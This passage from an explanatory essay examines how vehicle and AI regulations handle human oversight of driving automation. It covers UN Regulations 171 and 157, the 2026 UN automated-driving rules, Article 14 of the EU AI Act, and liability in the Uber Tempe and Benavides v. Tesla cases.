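The check on whether the driver is available is looser. The system must have detected two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Without them, it must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover. If the driver lost consciousness, the car could therefore travel for 45 seconds before making the request, and it would then normally have to wait another ten before starting to stop. At 120 km/h, it would cover 1.8 kilometres in those 55 seconds.

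### Regulation 171 and the driver who must keep watching

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems. It keeps the driver responsible throughout, and the main thing the car must do for the driver is detect when they stop paying attention.

In the original 2024 version, a car travelling above 10 km/h must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, strengthen the warning within another three seconds, and order the driver to take control within five seconds after that. If the driver still does nothing, the car must start stopping within ten seconds of the first strengthened warning. In the slowest sequence allowed, the car therefore starts stopping 18 seconds after the driver looks away, by which time it has travelled 600 metres at 120 km/h. The San Antonio driver had 12 seconds in which he could have seen the stationary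 Honda. Had he looked away for all 12, a car using the slowest sequence would not have ordered him to take control until one second after the crash.

| | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | The driver, with assistance | The system |
| What the human has to do | Watch the road throughout | Stay available and take over on request |
| Looking away | Warning after 5 s at the latest | Allowed |
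| When the car starts to stop | At most 10 s after the first strengthened warning | At least 10 s after the request |

The ten seconds in the last row limit how long a Level 2 car may continue with an inattentive driver, whereas at Level 3 they guarantee the driver time to respond.

Regulation 171 also lets a 0.2-second glance at the road count as renewed attention, the same threshold as in BlueCruise. However, it requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away, which BlueCruise's timer lacked. Manufacturers choose the strategy, so how well this works will depend on what approval authorities accept.

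In the regulation's introduction, UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind, and that nobody can guarantee drivers will read and understand the information manufacturers must give them. It also warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better, yet the regulation still relies on their supervision. UNECE accepts that a car may not always be able to follow every country's traffic rules during a manoeuvre, and says the "driver's continued involvement in the driving task is deemed to compensate for this".

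### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, including cars with no human ready to take over, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

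The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. One, which will be Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Regulation 185 can therefore come into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The other version is a global technical regulation, which each country has to work into its own law.

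For people in the driver's seat, the important distinction is whether a feature needs a fallback user. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a system that needs one must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If there is no fallback user or they fail to respond, the car must bring itself to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition.

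Much depends on what counts as ready, and one clause concerns where the user has looked. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, divides the relevant area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. A look at one zone may be enough, depending on the system and the situation. One look through the windscreen would clearly be too little for a driver who needs to change lanes, since most drivers who changed lanes in Gold's experiment never looked over their shoulder.

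One proposal in the same drafts would have manufacturers test their systems on a range of people who resemble the expected users, not only on engineers. Another proposal, from Britain, would let a car with a fallback user respond to a police officer's instructions by handing over control. The working group left remote assistance for later.

Regulation 157 sets a number of seconds that an inspector can check with a stopwatch. The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. This approach suits systems too varied for one test track, but it matters more how words like "ready" are interpreted. The forum will not vote on the guidance before March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for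 Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Outside vehicle law, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the most detailed legal duty to make oversight possible. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

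| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
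| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, clauses (a) and (c) concern epistemic access, and (d) and (e) concern causal power. The "safe state" requirement in (e) is a valuable addition because a button that stopped a car in a motorway lane would not meet it. If Summer Yue's email agent had been a high-risk system, her messages to it would not have met the requirement either.

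Clause (b) is the weakest because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias. A similar warning about rare hazards made no difference in one of the experiments Song and Wolfe reanalysed.

Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a person to intervene. A provider could supply a clear explanation and a working stop button to someone who has half a second to use them. That person arguably cannot oversee the system "effectively", as the article's first paragraph requires, but a regulator would have to establish this case by case. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

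The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 will not apply directly to cars on either date. The Act excludes vehicles from most of its provisions because they already have their own approval system, but it requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Commission would do this through laws like its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approving fully automated vehicles. Someone who buys a Level 2 car in Europe cannot use Article 14 to demand a better stop button and has to rely on Regulation 171 instead.

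### Who counts as the driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat a new legal role, the user-in-charge. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of the legal terms, the user-in-charge is, with some exceptions, protected from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised feature is driving. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the driving instead and can face civil penalties or lose its authorisation. The full authorisation scheme is not yet in force.

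The protection ends if the car requests a takeover and the time allowed for it runs out. Suppose a British car gives its user ten seconds. If it hits a barrier after seven, the user is protected and the company has to account for the crash. If it drifts into another car after twelve, the user may face prosecution as the driver, even if they never noticed the request. The Act deals with late takeovers by fixing the moment when responsibility moves to the user, so it matters a great deal whether the time allowed is long enough for people who react slowly as well as for average ones.

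German law has a less definite boundary. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but must take over without delay if the car requests it or if obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive properly. The second duty resembles the SAE standard's requirement to respond to evident failures, and leaves a court to decide what should have been obvious to someone reading a message. In South Korea, drivers must respond promptly to a request. China's new standard also sets a requirement for the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must make a minimal risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over. This applies to new models from July 2027 and to all a year later.

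### What American law leaves open

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. Florida and Texas treat an automated driving system as the car's operator while the system is switched on. In Texas, traffic tickets generally go to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorised to run it. These laws apply to systems that do all the driving, so a person using a Level 2 system is still the driver.

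There are no federal rules on how a Level 2 system must keep that driver attentive. After investigating the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) wrote to the transport department, NHTSA and Ford on 14 April to ask for changes. It wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring that

- warns about short glances away that add up over time
- can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it
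- repeats its alerts often enough to keep the driver's eyes off the road as little as possible.

The first two would have addressed the failures in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and are more specific than anything in Regulation 171's section on monitoring. The NTSB also wants Level 2 cars to record what their systems were doing and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It wants the department to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds for such systems.

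None of this is binding, because the NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2017 it asked for standard crash data from automated systems, and in 2026 it closed those requests as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced them. The UN's new global technical regulation does not automatically bind the United States either. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that the country would first have to put the regulation through its own national process, and may decide not to adopt it. The regulation also covers automated driving systems but not Level 2.

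### The nearest human

All these rules leave some drivers responsible for failures they were badly placed to correct. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this often happens when people work with automated systems. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France 447, in which the copilots made the fatal inputs but had a misleading stall warning.

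In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how officials should supervise algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and point to the human who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require the agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the system.

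The experiments on vigilance and automation bias support his first conclusion. The second is harder to prove, because we would need to know whether the agency would have rejected the system if it could not cite human oversight as a safeguard. But Regulation 171 contains reasoning very close to what he describes, since it accepts that a car may break traffic rules on the grounds that an attentive driver will compensate.

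A good reply to both is that a Level 2 driver chooses to switch the system on, benefits from it and has been told to keep watching. Drivers also have considerable control, because they can brake at any moment or leave the system off. If manufacturers paid for every crash, drivers would have less reason to watch the road, and the people they hit would bear the consequences. Sterz and colleagues likewise list accountability as one factor that can make an overseer more attentive.

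It is uncertain how much legal responsibility adds to people's attention. Drivers already risk their own lives by looking away, and the San Antonio driver did so although he was legally responsible throughout, so the duty isn't enough to keep everyone watching. People might still watch less without it, but no experiment described here has tested that.

The reply is also much stronger for some failures than for others. It is fair to expect a driver to put down a phone, but less fair to expect them to notice a stationary car when they reasonably believe the system will brake for it and the manual never mentions that it won't. The argument also allows the manufacturer to share responsibility, since having to pay for a bad monitoring system gives it a reason to take more care too.

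### The Uber operator

The Tempe crash looks like a clear example of Elish's argument. In March 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of the victim's family within days of the crash.

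Only the woman in the driver's seat faced criminal punishment. Neither the engineers who programmed the braking delay nor the managers who left her to watch alone faced charges. The NTSB named Uber's inadequate safety management among the causes, but its findings carry no penalty.

Elish's description fits less well on the question of control, because the operator had working brakes and the NTSB thought an attentive person could have prevented the crash. She also knew she was being paid to watch the road. Blaming her was therefore more justified than blaming someone whose stop button was disconnected. The stronger complaint is that criminal law dealt only with her share of the responsibility.

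Green's argument explains more of what happened before the crash. The operator's presence made it seem acceptable to test an unfinished system on a public road at night. If Arizona had required evidence that one person could watch effectively for hours, Uber would have had to examine the inward-facing video that its supervisors rarely reviewed.

The case also gives some support to holding the operator liable, because a test operator who could watch television without any legal risk would be an even worse safeguard. But a prosecution that begins more than two years after a crash is a slower and less certain way to keep operators attentive than the camera alerts and second operator that Uber introduced afterwards.

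### The Florida verdict against Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility on 1 August 2025 for a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. A man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had both been standing beside the Chevrolet.

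Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted he had been careless. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had led them to expect too much of it. The driver testified that he had thought the car would brake if something was in front of it. The drivers in Volvo's experiment had similar expectations of their cars.

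The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the harm at $129 million and added punitive damages against the company:

*Tesla's bill = 0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = about $243 million*

The driver had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

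The verdict counts against the strongest reading of Elish, on which the human absorbs the blame and the company escapes it. It also weakens the claim that holding a manufacturer responsible must excuse drivers, because the jury assigned this driver twice as much fault as Tesla. The size of the award also matters for incentives, since a company that expected to pay only a third of the harm from such crashes would undervalue a better monitoring system. Tesla's bill is nearly twice the full $129 million of harm.

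The Florida verdict does not set a general rule, though. In October 2023, a California jury had cleared Tesla over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs blamed on Autopilot. Juries decide on the evidence about one car and one driver, and the two verdicts leave manufacturers unsure what they must do to avoid liability. The Florida plaintiffs also waited more than six years for a verdict and needed detailed data from the car to show what Autopilot had been doing. Without the recording requirements that the NTSB wants, future plaintiffs may have little evidence beyond the account of the driver, who is the easiest person to blame.
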